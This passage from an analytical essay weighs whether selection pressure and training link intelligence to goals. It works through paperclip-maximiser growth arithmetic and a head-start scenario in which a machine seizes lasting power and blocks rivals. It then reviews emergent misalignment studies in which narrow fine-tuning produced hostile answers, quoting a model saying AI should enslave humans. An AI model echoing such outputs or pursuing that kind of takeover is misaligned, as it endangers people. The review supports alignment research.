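The estimate in the titanium cart example suggests that the disadvantage may be small, at most a few per cent of the computation needed for checking plans. A small disadvantage could still be decisive if competition went on for long enough. Suppose caring about paperclips slows an agent's growth by 1 per cent, so that it doubles its resources 99 times while a rival doubles its resources 100 times. If they started with equal resources, the agent would end up with half as much as its rival.

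But growth can't go on forever. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even an agent that began with one atom could double its holdings only about 266 times. By then the maximiser would still have 16 per cent as much as its rival, and a sevenfold head start would have kept it ahead throughout. A penalty of 10 per cent would leave it with about a hundred-millionth as much. So selection might eliminate paperclip maximisers, but only if the penalty is fairly large or if competition works through something other than growth.

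The essay treats a head start as the strongest objection to its view. A machine with a stupid goal, such as making paperclips, might need to win only once, because it could then prevent any rival from appearing. The essay replies that keeping power over a whole solar system would be a hard intellectual problem, so the machine would have to keep developing. That may be true, but the machine could become cleverer at keeping power and still want paperclips.

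One reader also objected that ants are very successful without being intelligent, and that quick and numerous agents might do better than clever ones in a world of small programs that copy themselves using few resources. Another thought the conclusion had no implications for alignment. That seems a little strong, but an agent that uses up the Earth to become more intelligent would be as bad for us as one that uses it for paperclips.

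To its credit, the essay lists observations that would count against its thesis. For example, increasingly capable models might keep their original training targets through large changes in how they understand the world, or agents with narrow goals might regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence. These are questions about how real systems develop, and experiments on trained models could begin to answer them.

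### A lesson about code that spread

Jan Betley and colleagues found a case of traits going together in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot, by training it further on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time and gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions. The original model gave no such answers to those questions. For instance, when asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans.

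The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's English summary (2026), they found it in several models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, but how the behaviour spreads remained unclear.

The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the 20 per cent comes from eight questions that the team selected. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. The most informative control used the same kind of flawed code but presented it as material for a computer security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. So writing insecure code wasn't enough to change the model's other answers, and the apparent reason for writing it seems to have mattered.

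In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in Qwen models with 32 billion parameters and in Microsoft's Phi-4. Their training data included risky financial advice, bad advice about car maintenance and answers posted on a chemistry website. In most cases, the better a model learned the narrow lesson, the more misaligned it became in other areas. The team tried several learning rate schedules when training on the financial advice, but none clearly improved the models' behaviour for the same amount of learning.

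Their chemistry data give a reason not to explain everything by bad intentions. They trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to the same questions. The downvoted answers did more damage, but even the upvoted ones caused some broad misalignment. Fine-tuning may cause this misalignment partly by erasing earlier safety training. The effect was also uneven, as some questions still got harmless answers.

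Nadaf tested whether the effect depends on a structure that exists before fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated topics. He then blocked this pattern of activity throughout fine-tuning on bad data.

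| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned as usual | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the pattern blocked | 0.0% |
| Original model with the pattern added at increasing strength | up to 45.4% |

Blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. This is good evidence that something like a "reckless speaker" already existed in this model, and that fine-tuning used it. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, which may be partly why it prevented the broader misalignment.

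Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original contrast in his model's answers. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. He found a small difference in the expected direction in the first step of training. His results come from one fairly small model, so they don't overturn the original control result, but they suggest that the control may not always work.

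### What the coupling is evidence of

These experiments are evidence against the idea that training picks each of a model's traits separately at random. A model trained on human writing has learned which habits tend to occur together in people, so a developer who changes one habit may change many others. Many combinations of traits that we can describe may also be very unlikely to come out of such training, so simply counting them is a less plausible way to judge what to expect.

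These experiments are much weaker evidence about how intelligence relates to goals. They link one kind of bad conduct to another, not to low intelligence. In Nadaf's main experiment, the misaligned model's answers still averaged 85.9 out of 100 for coherence. If intelligence kept a model's conduct good, training on a few thousand examples of bad code or bad advice shouldn't have changed that conduct so easily. But none of these models was a superintelligence, and it is debatable whether a model that praises dictators has any final goal or is only continuing in the voice of someone who would praise them.

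The results also come from one way of building minds, which is to train a network to predict human text and then adjust it. The coupling is therefore more like a shared selection history than constitutive dependence. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, which found that a model becomes generally misaligned much more easily than it becomes misaligned on one subject, and that general misalignment is more stable. This finding is about what training tends to produce, and doesn't imply that the narrow kind is impossible. Betley's educational control had already come close to producing it, with a model that wrote insecure code but mostly behaved well otherwise.
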